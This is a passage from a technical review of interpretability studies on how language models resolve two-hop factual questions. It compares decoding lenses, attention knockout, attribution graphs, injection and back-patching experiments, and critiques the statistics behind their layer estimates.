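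When Gurnee and colleagues counted an intermediate concept as recovered if it ranked highly at any layer, the Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt, but only modestly on two-hop facts. A method that recovers the bridge entity late still gets full credit on this measure, so the difference in the depth at which the two lenses recover it is more informative for locating the first hop.

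In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) compared the two lenses in four open models, using mostly TwoHopFact statements. They read the bridge entity at the final token, after scripted participants in a conversation had all given the same wrong answer. When the model adopted that answer, the Jacobian lens still ranked the original bridge entity among the top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated control entity. The gap between the two rates was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma-4-E4B. With the logit lens, the gap was at most 6 points in these models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 3 points with the Jacobian lens.

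For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the layers had been selected because the Jacobian lens did better there on a separate set of questions, so some of its advantage is built in. No such selection was made for Gemma, and when Gemma answered correctly on its own, the two lenses performed about equally, at 82 and 78 points. The Jacobian lens can therefore recover bridge entities that the logit lens misses, but how much it helps depends on the model and the situation.

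The basic Jacobian lens, like the logit lens, works with single tokens. According to the review, it will probably miss some concepts and produce some false positives, because an average over ordinary text only roughly indicates what a direction represents. Both lenses are also only observational, as *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) points out.

The lack of readings in early layers has no settled explanation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the Jacobian lens may fail there, or that the hidden states may not yet contain anything the model could put into words. Patchscopes recovers bridge entities at these depths, though in other models and using additional layers. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the Jacobian lens recovered the state from layer 7 of 34, so the layer at which readings begin evidently varies between models. *U-Space* (2026) tested a later variant, the R-lens,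 on a task about models' uncertainty and found no improvement in early layers.

### Errors in the first decodable layer

A bridge entity counts as decodable after a single match, even an accidental one. Accidental matches are most likely for famous entities, which a model is likely to name whatever vector it receives. Biran and colleagues used well-documented bridge entities. Liu and colleagues found that Patchscopes output from shallow layers is noisy enough to match an entity of interest by accident, so they report results with and without filters that discard suspect outputs.

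The control used by Ni and Zou is a more direct remedy. It would be easy to add to Patchscopes by counting how often the model names, for example, Paul McCartney when the query describes John Lennon. If McCartney appears nearly as often as Lennon in the early layers, the early readings of Lennon are weak evidence that the model has identified him by then.

Taking the first hit makes accidental matches more damaging, because it favours early layers. Suppose that a 32-layer model never represents the bridge entity and each source layer has a 2.5% chance of an accidental match. The share of queries with at least one match would be

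$$1 - 0.975^{32} \approx 56\%,$$

the same as the share of correct queries in LLaMA 2 7B where Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity. The mean first match would come at about layer 14, well before the middle of the network.

The mean layer in LLaMA 2 7B was 8.9, so accidental matches spread evenly across the layers do not explain it. But accidental matches concentrated in the shallow layers could lower the mean further. Researchers could reduce this problem by requiring matches in several consecutive layers, or by reporting the share of queries that match at each layer.

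The mean first layer also leaves out every query where the method never recovers the bridge entity. For LLaMA 3 8B, the figure of 8.9 describes only 46% of the correct subset. If the model resolved the first hop at layer 16 in all the remaining cases, the true mean would be

$$0.46 \times 8.9 + 0.54 \times 16 \approx 12.7.$$

It is better to report, for each layer, the share of all queries in which the bridge entity has become decodable by that layer, since this also counts the queries in which it never does. A median over all queries would be undefined, because fewer than half have a first decodable layer.

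Biran and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds because their methods can miss information that is present. The share of questions for which the bridge entity can be decoded is a lower bound as long as accidental matches are rare. The first layer at which it can be decoded is not, because missed readings push that estimate later, while accidental matches and the additional processing in Patchscopes push it earlier.

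Liu and colleagues' results show how uncertain these averages can be. Their early figure for the bridge entity in Llama 3 8B, layer 4.61, came from MQuAKE questions, while the same unfiltered Patchscopes set-up gave a mean of 8.9 on the Wikidata queries. In their results, the head entity first became decodable at the same token slightly later than the bridge entity, at a mean layer of 4.72, and it also came later in GPT-J, at 4.83. A model can't look up the performer of a song before it has identified the song, so these small differences can't reflect the order of the lookups. They may come from noise or from averaging over different queries, since each mean includes only the queries where that entity was decodable.

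Whether a bridge entity counts as decodable in a given layer can also depend on the rank cut-off the researcher chooses. Ni and Zou found a large advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens when they required the bridge entity to rank in the top 100. When they dropped this threshold and compared ranks directly, the logit lens placed the original bridge entity above the control about as clearly as the Jacobian lens did in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more clearly in Gemma.

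Finally, papers number layers differently. "Layer 31" is the top layer of a 32-layer model if the count starts at 0, but the second-highest if it starts at 1. Some software counts the input vectors as layer 0. In the work on Claude, layer 38 means 38% of the way through the network. An error of one layer is larger than several of the differences between correct and incorrect queries in the table above, so those comparisons are safe only within a single study that numbers all its layers the same way.

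## Finding where the answer appears and how the bridge reaches it

After a model has represented John Lennon at "Imagine", information still has to move to the final token, "is", where the answer, Yoko Ono, has to appear. Researchers look for this transfer by blocking the flow of information between the two tokens, and they look for the answer by decoding the final token's representation at each layer.

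### Attention knockout

An attention head at the final token gives each position $j$ a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

It then collects information from every position in proportion to these weights. Attention knockout sets one of the scores so low that the weight becomes zero. Biran and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Run the query normally and record the answer, "Yoko Ono".
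2. Run it again, but in one layer set the score that "is" gives to "Imagine" to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the final token receives nothing from "Imagine" in that layer.
3. Do the same in adjacent layers, so that the block covers seven in a row.
4. Check the answer. If the model no longer gives "Yoko Ono", these layers were carrying information it needed.
5. Repeat with the block in other layers.

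They blocked several layers together because Geva and colleagues had found that a fact reaches the final token over many layers, so blocking one may have no effect. This locates the transfer less precisely, since seven layers are more than a fifth of a 32-layer model. In this query no token stands between "Imagine" and "is", so the block removes the only path between them in those layers. In a possessive query such as "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the information could still reach "is" through the words in between.

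Setting a score to minus infinity also increases the weights on the other words, because the weights must still add up to 1. If the final token gives "Imagine" a weight of 0.5, "performer" 0.3 and all other words together 0.2, masking "Imagine" doubles the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4. A changed answer could then come partly from this extra weight. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by zeroing the weight on the masked word after the model has calculated all the weights, which leaves the others at 0.3 and 0.2.

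In one study of a simpler task, Qwen3-8B had to repeat a name from its prompt. Blocking attention to the name did the most damage in two separate groups of layers, both in the second half of the network, and very little around layer 24, which lies between them. If the final token also collects a bridge entity in separate stages, a single "transfer layer" describes only part of the process.

### Detecting the transfer in six models

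Biran and colleagues also checked whether John Lennon was present at the final token. One check was Patchscopes, used as at the mention-end token. The other was sublayer projection, which applies the logit lens to what a single sublayer adds instead of to the whole hidden state. For the MLP sublayer at position $i$ in layer $l$, it is

$$\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(m_i^{(l)})\right),$$

and for attention, $a_i^{(l)}$ replaces $m_i^{(l)}$. If the bridge entity is the top token, the update counts as containing it.

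They counted a transfer when any of the three methods gave a positive result. By that rule, they detected information passing from the mention-end token to the final token in 78–97% of correct queries. They first detected it, on average, 31–40% of the way through the network, and they place the transfer mostly in the middle layers.

Accepting any one of three signs is a lenient criterion. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the final token in 34% of correct queries, while the combined figure is 82%. For the other 48%, the evidence comes only from knockout or projection. A knockout can't show what information was passed on. "Imagine" is the only word that names the song, so blocking it would also make a model lose the answer if it went straight from the song to Yoko Ono.

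Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, divided two-hop queries into two sets for each model. The first contained queries that the model appeared to answer by a shortcut, for example because it still gave the right answer with part of the query masked. The second contained queries that passed the shortcut checks and for which the model knew the single facts and named the bridge entity when asked to write out its steps. For LLaMA 2 7B, the first set had 1,878 queries and the second had 328.

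They then blocked the final token's attention to the head entity, seven layers at a time in LLaMA 2 7B and ten in LLaMA 2 13B. Blocking it at the most damaging layers lowered the probability of the answer by 40–50% for both the latent-reasoning and the shortcut queries. But the two sets differed greatly in what the head entity's last token contained. Of the 1,000 words that the logit lens ranked highest there in LLaMA 2 7B, 58% appeared in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity for the latent-reasoning queries, compared with 5% for the shortcut queries.

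A knockout at this position therefore has much the same effect whether or not the state contains much about the bridge entity. The 78–97% is good evidence that the final token depends on information from the mention-end token, but weaker evidence that this information is about John Lennon. Yang, Sun and colleagues also lowered the scores of words related to the bridge entity and adjusted the hidden state to match. This made the answer less likely in the latent-reasoning set, which suggests that the model was using the bridge entity. The test doesn't isolate the bridge entity's effect, though, because the same edit slightly raised the scores of words related to the head entity.

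### The answer at the final token

To find the second hop, Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the final token and looked for the answer, such as Yoko Ono. They also used sublayer projection to find updates that promote the predicted token, meaning updates in which it ranks first. The table below covers queries the model answered correctly. Each cell gives the share of queries with a positive result, then the mean first layer at which that result appeared.

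| Model (layers) | Transfer detected | Bridge decodable at final token | Answer decodable at final token | Attention promotes prediction | MLP promotes prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 86%, 12.8 | 41%, 15.3 | 73%, 16.2 | 26%, 24.7 | 33%, 25.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 82%, 15.5 | 34%, 18.2 | 71%, 16.9 | 29%, 32.0 | 69%, 33.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 78%, 10.2 | 37%, 14.3 | 74%, 13.5 | 10%, 26.7 | 18%, 27.8 |
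| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 90%, 29.1 | 46%, 35.2 | 86%, 30.7 | 22%, 56.3 | 48%, 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 97%, 11.9 | 75%, 11.4 | 80%, 14.1 | 12%, 21.8 | 36%, 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 94%, 11.2 | 66%, 12.2 | 77%, 13.5 | 28%, 22.2 | 39%, 22.4 |

Patchscopes decoded the answer at the final token in 71–86% of the queries the model answered correctly. The top layer must have contained at least the answer's first token in all of these queries, so the missing 14–29% are failures of the method, as Biran and colleagues acknowledge. This failure rate roughly indicates how often Patchscopes misses an entity that is present, which no one can measure directly for the bridge.

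In every model, MLP updates promoted the predicted token in more of the correct queries than attention updates did. But on average, an MLP update first promotes the prediction 6 to 37 layers after the answer becomes decodable, so MLP sublayers may only strengthen an answer that the model has already found rather than perform the second lookup. In the single-fact account, attention at the final token extracts the answer. Liu and colleagues found that disrupting deep-layer attention at the final token had clear effects, which grew with the number of hops. This supports a similar role for attention in longer chains.

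LLaMA 2 13B was the only model in which the predicted token ranked first in an MLP update for more than half of the correct queries. A token that never ranks first in any single update can still become the prediction if many updates each raise it a little.

Biran and colleagues searched for the answer only at the final token, so their results can't rule out that it appears earlier in the sentence. In the sets that Yang, Sun and colleagues compiled, the logit lens ranked the answer about 980th on average at the head entity's last token, before the layers where information moved to later tokens. LLaMA 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so this rank is high for a word the model isn't about to write, but it may reflect only a general association with the head entity.

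Zahedi and colleagues found clearer cases in Gemma-3-4B-it. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the country containing the Sydney Opera House and told it to think step by step. The Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written anything. For 43% of the 44 two-hop questions that the model answered correctly, the lens ranked the answer first somewhere before the written reasoning, compared with at most 5% for a plausible wrong answer. They did not test whether the model used these early answers.

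### A timeline for LLaMA 2 13B

Taken together, the averages for one 40-layer model give this sequence:

1. **Layer 7.7 (19% of the depth):** the bridge entity becomes decodable at the mention-end token.
2. **Layer 15.5 (39%):** the first sign of a transfer to the final token appears.
3. **Layer 16.9 (42%):** the answer becomes decodable at the final token.
4. **Layer 33.1 (83%):** an MLP update at the final token promotes the predicted token.

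This order matches the usual map, but each average covers a different group of queries, from 49% of the correct subset in the first step to 82% in the second. The 1.4 layers between the second and third steps are therefore a poor estimate of how many layers the second lookup takes. The transfer also isn't confined to a single layer. It can continue until late in the network, as the reading window Shi measured shows, so the first sign of it indicates only where it starts.

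The longest gap, about 16 layers, is between the point where the answer is decodable and the point where the model is about to output it. Part of this gap comes from the different criteria used to detect the two points. Patchscopes is lenient, for the same reasons as at the mention-end token, whereas sublayer projection requires the token to rank first in a single update.

The difference between representing an entity and preparing its name for output also matters here. Zahedi and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens's direction for a word with the logit lens's direction, which corresponds to immediate output. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, was 0.06 at layer 8 of Gemma-3-4B-it, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Adding the logit lens's direction for a new word at the final token made the model predict that word in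 at least 90% of cases from layers 6–8 onwards. The Jacobian lens's direction reached that rate only from layers 22–30.

Competition between candidates can also delay the output. At the final token of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Austin" entered the Jacobian lens's top five in layer 26, but "Dallas" remained the top word until "Austin" replaced it in layer 31. Both readings came from the same lens, so a change of method can't explain the five-layer gap.

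*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a similar Dallas question. Neurons that promote capitals in general were in layers 17 to 23, and those that promote "Austin" were in layers 30 and 31, the model's last two.

### The bridge entity at the final token

If the usual map is a strict relay, the model copies John Lennon to the final token, "is", before looking up his spouse, so Lennon should appear there before Yoko Ono. The averages fit this order in LLaMA 2 7B and both Pythia models. In the other three LLaMA models, the answer appears first, by about one layer in LLaMA 2 13B and LLaMA 3 8B and by 4.5 layers in LLaMA 3 70B. In the 70B model, the answer first becomes decodable at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge entity at layer 35.2.

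These averages don't refute a relay, because they cover different queries. For LLaMA 3 70B, the bridge's average comes from 46% of the correct queries and the answer's from 86%. Suppose that in the 46%, the bridge appears at layer 35.2 and the answer at layer 37, as a relay requires. If the answer appears at layer 23.5 in the other 40%, where Patchscopes misses the bridge, its overall average is

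$$\frac{46 \times 37 + 40 \times 23.5}{86} \approx 30.7.$$

The results for Pythia 6.9B contain a reversal of this kind. A decodable bridge entity at the final token counts as a sign of transfer, so in any one query the first sign of transfer can't come later than the bridge. Yet the average layer is 11.9 for the transfer and 11.4 for the bridge. A proper test of the relay would have to compare the two layers within each query.

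In the four LLaMA models, Patchscopes never found the bridge entity at the final token in 54–66% of correct queries, which is harder to reconcile with a relay. It missed the answer there in only 14–29%. Patchscopes may be worse at detecting bridges than answers, but the bridge may also often be absent from the final token.

The model may not need a representation of John Lennon at the final token, "is". If an attention head extracted the spouse from the representation of Lennon at "Imagine", as in the single-fact account, it could deliver Yoko Ono directly to "is". The second lookup would then happen during the transfer.

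Zahedi and colleagues' experiments favour this explanation for questions about capitals. They copied hidden states from a question about Oakland into the one about Dallas. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the state at the final token changed it only from layer 25. So by layer 25, the information needed for the answer had reached the final token. But as described earlier, replacing Texas with California there almost never produced the new capital. For cities outside the US, the equivalent replacement worked in at most 22% of pairs.

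They conclude that the model computes the capital from the state represented at the city's name. That is probably right, but in these late layers the direction they used for the replacement increasingly resembles the direction for output. The edit may therefore have pushed the model towards writing "California" without changing another representation of Texas that it could use for a lookup.

### Attribution graphs

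If the final token doesn't use the bridge entity for the second lookup, something else must explain why it is sometimes decodable there. Attribution graphs suggest an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes the Dallas sentence. They build a graph in four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the MLP neurons. It consists of features, units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For Haiku they used 30 million.
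2. Run the prompt through the substitute, with the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model and a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, and discard weak contributors.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes capitals in general. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside the two steps.

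Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the group of features that promotes capitals largely unaffected. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features taken from a version of the sentence about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Because of the causal mask, only the tokens "Dallas" and "is" could carry Texas features activated by "Dallas". The simplified diagram groups features by meaning, so it doesn't separate the two tokens, and the swap acts on the whole group. The edits in Gemma-3-4B-it are better evidence of position, and they point to "Dallas".

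Attribution graphs also reveal little about the transfer, because they hold attention patterns fixed and so can't explain why the final token attends to "Dallas". The Dallas sentence is a selected success, since Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of Texas feature in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. One kind responds to Texas as a concept. The other promotes the word "Texas" as output and is active at words such as "is" in the later half of the network. The bridge entity can therefore be present at the final token as a competing answer.

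Steering experiments support this. On the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, suppressing the "capital" step on the Dallas sentence produced "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" step produced "Albany", the capital of New York. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, changing the activity of one "capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. Gemma-3-4B-it makes the same error without intervention, giving "Florida" as the capital of the state containing Tampa.

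A rival answer of this kind would explain why the bridge entity sometimes becomes decodable at the final token after the answer does. Under Patchscopes, a model that is close to outputting "John Lennon" would count as representing him at that token. The evidence for rival answers comes from questions about capitals, where a state is a plausible wrong answer. Nobody has shown that rival answers account for the late bridge readings in Biran and colleagues' queries.

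The intermediate step is easy to find in such graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to group Gemma-2-2B's features for 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. GPT-5 mini found a group for the bridge in 97 graphs. Human reviewers found bridge features in two of the other three. Suppressing the bridge groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely, even on questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. GPT-5 mini ignored layers and token positions when grouping the features, so these results show that the bridge entity is usually present but not where it appears.

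Success on capitals may not carry over to other facts. Birardi and Paulo swapped groups of features between pairs of prompts and obtained the new capital in 73% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features in the same layers. The same procedure worked in 78% of pairs for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. For each pair, they could swap any combination of the features for the head entity, the bridge and the answer, and they counted the best result, so some of these successes may come from inserting the answer directly.

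## Testing by intervention which layers need the bridge entity

Decoding "John Lennon" from the hidden state at "Imagine" shows that the model could use this information, but not that it does. To find out which layers need it, researchers change the hidden state at the mention-end token, or stop later tokens from attending to that token, and check whether the model still answers "Yoko Ono".

The first experiments of this kind aimed to correct wrong answers. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, studied GPT-2 on prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". They converted the missing name, "The Great Barrier Reef", into a vector and added it to the output of one attention layer. In GPT-2 Small this made "Australia" 189% more likely, and the largest gain they report is 424%. Adding common words chosen without regard to the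 prompt mostly made the right answer less likely. But on the automatically generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of 0.00086, which a gain of 424% would raise only to about 0.0045.

*Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced the decoding method, moved one of the model's own hidden states instead. For "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", the experimenters processed the description of the company separately, took the state at its last token and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". On 46 queries, this raised Vicuna 13B's accuracy from 20% to 50%. A query counted as correct if any combination of source and target layers worked. The paper also describes a method by Li and colleagues (2024) that corrects multi-hop errors by patching attention in the middle layers. These studies showed that supplying the bridge entity can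 repair an answer. Shi later used the same kind of insertion to test how late the bridge entity can be supplied.

### The reading window

Shi's injection test works as follows:

1. Run the model on the neutral sentence "This is about John Lennon" and save the hidden state at the last token of the name after one layer.
2. Run it on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and, after the same layer, replace the state at "Imagine" with the saved one.
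3. Let the model continue and check the answer.
4. Repeat with other layers.

The cutting test uses queries that the model already answers correctly. From a chosen layer upwards, it prevents every later position from attending to the mention-end token. This is broader than the attention knockout that Biran and colleagues used, which blocked attention only from the final token and only in seven layers at a time. Shi treats reading as finished at the lowest layer where the cut can start with the model still answering at least 90% of the queries correctly.

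| Model | Accuracy without injection | Best accuracy with injection | Accuracy with the bridge named | Layers where injection works | Layer where reading ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 | 26 |

Accuracy with the bridge entity named is roughly the best an injection could reach. Injection closes half of the gap between accuracy without injection and that ceiling in Qwen2.5, about three quarters in Llama-3 and nine tenths in Qwen3. With injection at higher layers, accuracy falls back towards the level without injection.

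Shi found a larger contrast with invented facts about people's holiday destinations, which Qwen3-4B had learned through further training. Injecting the destination at layers 8–16 raised second-hop accuracy from 10% to 80%, but accuracy reached at most 17% when the destination was injected at layer 24 or later.

The last layer at which injection works indicates where reading starts, and the lowest layer from which a cut does little harm indicates where reading ends. In the twelve-layer example given earlier, the answer needs transfers in layers 6 and 9, so injection works only up to layer 5, before the first transfer, and a cut is harmless only from layer 10, after the last transfer.

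In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading window therefore runs from about layer 10 to layer 24 of 28, which is half of the network. These bounds are averages over many queries, so the window for an individual query may be much shorter.

In a model trained on two-hop facts, the switch from the first hop to the second appears more abrupt. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to such a model and found strong evidence of the bridge entity at the first relation by layer 5. After that layer, the answer became more probable at the second relation. The paper calls layer 5 a transition layer, but logit lens results like these don't show when the second hop stops needing the bridge entity.

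Each end of Shi's window has its own source of error. A late injection could fail because the inserted state is unsuitable, even if later tokens are still taking in information. *Patchscopes* found that attributes of an entity become harder to extract in late layers, probably because the states there shift towards predicting the next token, which might be a full stop after "This is about John Lennon". The start of the window is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

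The reported end layer depends on the 90% rule. The exact threshold hardly matters in Qwen2.5, which keeps 86% of its correct answers when the cut starts at layer 22 and 99% when it starts at layer 24. The corresponding figures are 84% at layer 16 and 95% at layer 18 in Llama-3, and 81% at layer 24 and 93% at layer 26 in Qwen3. Even a cut from an early layer removes only 40–48% of the correct answers, so the 7% lost in Qwen3 with a cut from layer 26 is about 15–18% of the answers that depend on the mention-end token at all. Some of these queries evidently still use the bridge entity after the reported end.

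### Answers that survive the cut

The model still gives more than half of its correct answers after a cut from an early layer, though under the usual map it should lose nearly all of them. The reading window therefore describes fewer than half of the correct answers.

For some of the questions that survive the cut, the model may do the same two lookups at a different token. One of Shi's questions asks for the official language of "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". The description ends at "citizenship", but the model has already processed "country" and the full name by the end of "Lipnitskaya". It could identify the country there, and later positions could still get this information through attention after the cut. Even when the description ends with a name, the cut blocks only its last token, so later positions can still attend to the rest of the name.

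Guessing from the relation words probably explains few of the survivors. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5, Shi replaced the head entity with one that has a different bridge entity, and the model still gave the original answer on 7.9% of the questions. That experiment used other questions and a different prompt, so the rate may not carry over exactly, but it would have to be several times higher to explain half of the correct answers. The experiment can't detect a memorised link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, because changing the song breaks that link too. Such links may be common in questions about well-known people and works.

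The scoring may also contribute. If Shi's more lenient scoring rule applied here, a model could write "John Lennon" first and then read the name from its own output, which the cut doesn't block.

Repeating the cut on the shortcut-resistant SOCRATES queries would help separate these explanations. If far fewer answers survived, memorised links would be the likely cause. If about half survived again, researchers would have good reason to look for the first hop at other tokens.

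### Facts learned by fine-tuning

Invented facts reduce the problem of memorised links, because the original training data can't connect a person with the language or head of state of a country falsely assigned to them. Shi taught models facts such as that Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia by fine-tuning them, which means continuing their training on a small set of new sentences. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time. But when Shi asked Qwen2.5 for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship, it answered "Latvia".

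On 213 questions of this kind, all three models reached 30% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, they had answered 51–54% of these chains correctly with the original facts.

The hidden state at the end of the description suggests why. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, this state was closer to the old entity than to the new one in 77% of the questions before fine-tuning and in 62% afterwards. Shi also measured the state's relative distance to the new entity, where 0 means an exact match. The median at layer 24 rose from 0.70 to 0.79 after fine-tuning, so training had moved the state slightly further away. The model could state the new fact, but the mention-end token mostly still represented the old entity.

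Shi then replaced only the state at this token, at one layer inside the reading window, with the model's own representation of the new entity. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the training method used to teach the fact. The same replacement gave 35–45% in Llama-3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy, so the improvement depends on which entity the state represents, not merely on changing the state.

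The reverse test also worked in models trained with the method described earlier, which makes the state match the new entity. When Shi put the old entity back, accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%.

Together, these replacements are the best evidence so far that a two-hop answer can depend on the bridge entity at the mention-end token. Putting the right entity there can be enough to restore the answer, and removing it can make the model lose the answer. Ordinary models may depend less on this position than the removal result suggests, though, because Shi had trained the tested models to represent the bridge entity there.

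The training results also support a long reading window. When Shi trained the state to match the new entity at layer 10 in Qwen2.5, where reading starts, the relative distance grew to 0.56 by layer 24, and accuracy was 57–59%. Training it to match at layer 24, where reading ends, kept the distance at 0.16 and gave the 62–71% accuracy reported earlier. We would expect this if later tokens keep using the bridge entity after layer 10. It isn't a clean test of the late layers, because training a match at layer 24 also changes the layers below it.

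In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether the order in which layers store facts is the main obstacle to two-hop reasoning. They taught Llama 3 8B invented marriages and birthplaces, then asked where a person's spouse was born. The model recalled the single facts but answered the two-hop questions no better than chance. To put the facts in a usable order, they trained the marriages into layers 0–12 and the birthplaces into layers 12–24, keeping the other layers fixed each time, but accuracy remained near chance.

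They also argue that storage order isn't the whole explanation. If models stored facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50% or higher. This argument is convincing for fully invented facts. The layer experiment is less decisive, because training certain layers doesn't guarantee that the model retrieves the fact in those layers, and the staged training made the model worse at recalling single facts.

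Balesni and colleagues suggest that when the model learns about a marriage, it learns the spouse as something to output, but it needs the spouse in another form to look up a birthplace. Shi's results fit this closely. When the first fact was invented and the second was real, as in a question about the creator of someone's favourite programming language, the model answered roughly 20% of questions correctly without writing out its steps. On a similar set of questions, Shi's method reached 49% in Llama-3, compared with 17% for ordinary fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the bridge entity directly. A bridge entity in the wrong form can therefore make the second hop fail even when enough layers remain.

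### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues proposed that many failures instead occur because the first hop finishes too late. A model may store the fact that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono mainly in its lower layers. If it identifies Lennon only in a higher layer, it may not be able to retrieve that fact in the layers that remain.

They tested this with back-patching:

1. Run a query that the model answers wrongly and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after one layer, the source layer.
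2. Run the same query again and insert the saved state at "Imagine" in a lower layer, the target layer.
3. Let the layers above process it and check whether the model now answers "Yoko Ono".
4. Try other pairs of layers, and repeat the whole procedure at the final token.

The model thus processes the token through some of its layers twice, as looped models do by design. Unlike the injections above, this procedure doesn't require knowing the bridge entity. The table gives the share of failed queries that at least one pair of layers repaired, and the number of possible pairs in which the source layer is higher than the target layer.

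| Model | Repaired at the mention-end token | Repaired at the final token | Possible layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% | 496 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% | 780 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% | 496 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% | 630 |

These rates are high, but they come from choosing the best pair for each query after seeing the results. Suppose that back-patching did nothing useful and each pair had a 0.1% chance of changing the output to the right answer. If the pairs were independent, the share of queries with at least one success in a 32-layer model would be

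$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%,$$

and in an 80-layer model it would be about 96%. Neighbouring pairs tend to give similar results, so the true rate from chance would be lower, and nobody knows what chance to assign to a single pair. But these queries are ones for which the model knows both facts, so the right answer may need only a small push. Without a control, we can't tell how much of the 32–66% comes from useful computation.

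Counting only the best pair for each query also explains why back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers. Moving a state down one layer usually changes it very little, so for almost any query, some pair will leave a correct answer unchanged. The result doesn't show that one fixed pair would repair the failures without causing new ones. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that only some pairs work and that back-patching isn't yet a practical method. A stricter test would be to choose one pair using half of the queries and measure its effect on the other half, including queries the model already answered correctly.

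Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, ran a better-controlled version on another task. They asked Gemma 2 9B whether "bank" meant a geographical feature after a sentence about holding a fishing rod, and added unrelated sentences to make the question harder. Their hypothesis, which resembles the one about late first hops, is that the model has to work out the meaning of "bank" before the question's tokens use it, and may answer wrongly if they use it too soon.

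When they prevented tokens from attending to the sentence about fishing, accuracy fell only if the blocked layers were in the first half of the network. From around layer 20, the logit lens could also tell which answer the model would give. Moving a later state of "bank" into an earlier layer made the model more accurate, and two further experiments help to explain why:

- **Frozen back-patching.** They inserted the later state into every layer from the target up to the source, so that the token received no extra processing in between. This worked about as well as ordinary back-patching. The benefit therefore seems to come from making the finished meaning available earlier.
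- **Random noise.** They made twenty small random changes to the state at each layer they tested and again counted any success. This helped only slightly.

The noise had a standard deviation of only 1% or 5% of each value in the state. A back-patch probably changes the state much more, so the noise test may underestimate how often a large but meaningless change would succeed. The frozen version is the more useful control, but Biran and colleagues didn't run it on two-hop queries. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which studies factual questions about entities shown in images, compares its patches with others at randomly chosen positions, a control that would also suit two-hop queries.

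*Back Attention* (2025) turns the idea into a component of the model. After a normal run, lower layers attend to the stored states of higher layers at different positions. The model then processes the prompt again with this information added to its input. The attention scores determine which states to reuse, so nobody has to choose a pair of layers for each query.

### Did the first hop come too late?

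If late first hops cause the failures that back-patching repairs, the bridge entity should appear at a later layer in failed queries. On average, it does in only four of the six models. Pythia 6.9B is one of the two exceptions, yet it has the highest repair rate at the mention-end token. In LLaMA 2 13B, the other exception, back-patching repaired about a third of the failures. Lateness by this measure is therefore a poor predictor of whether back-patching will help.

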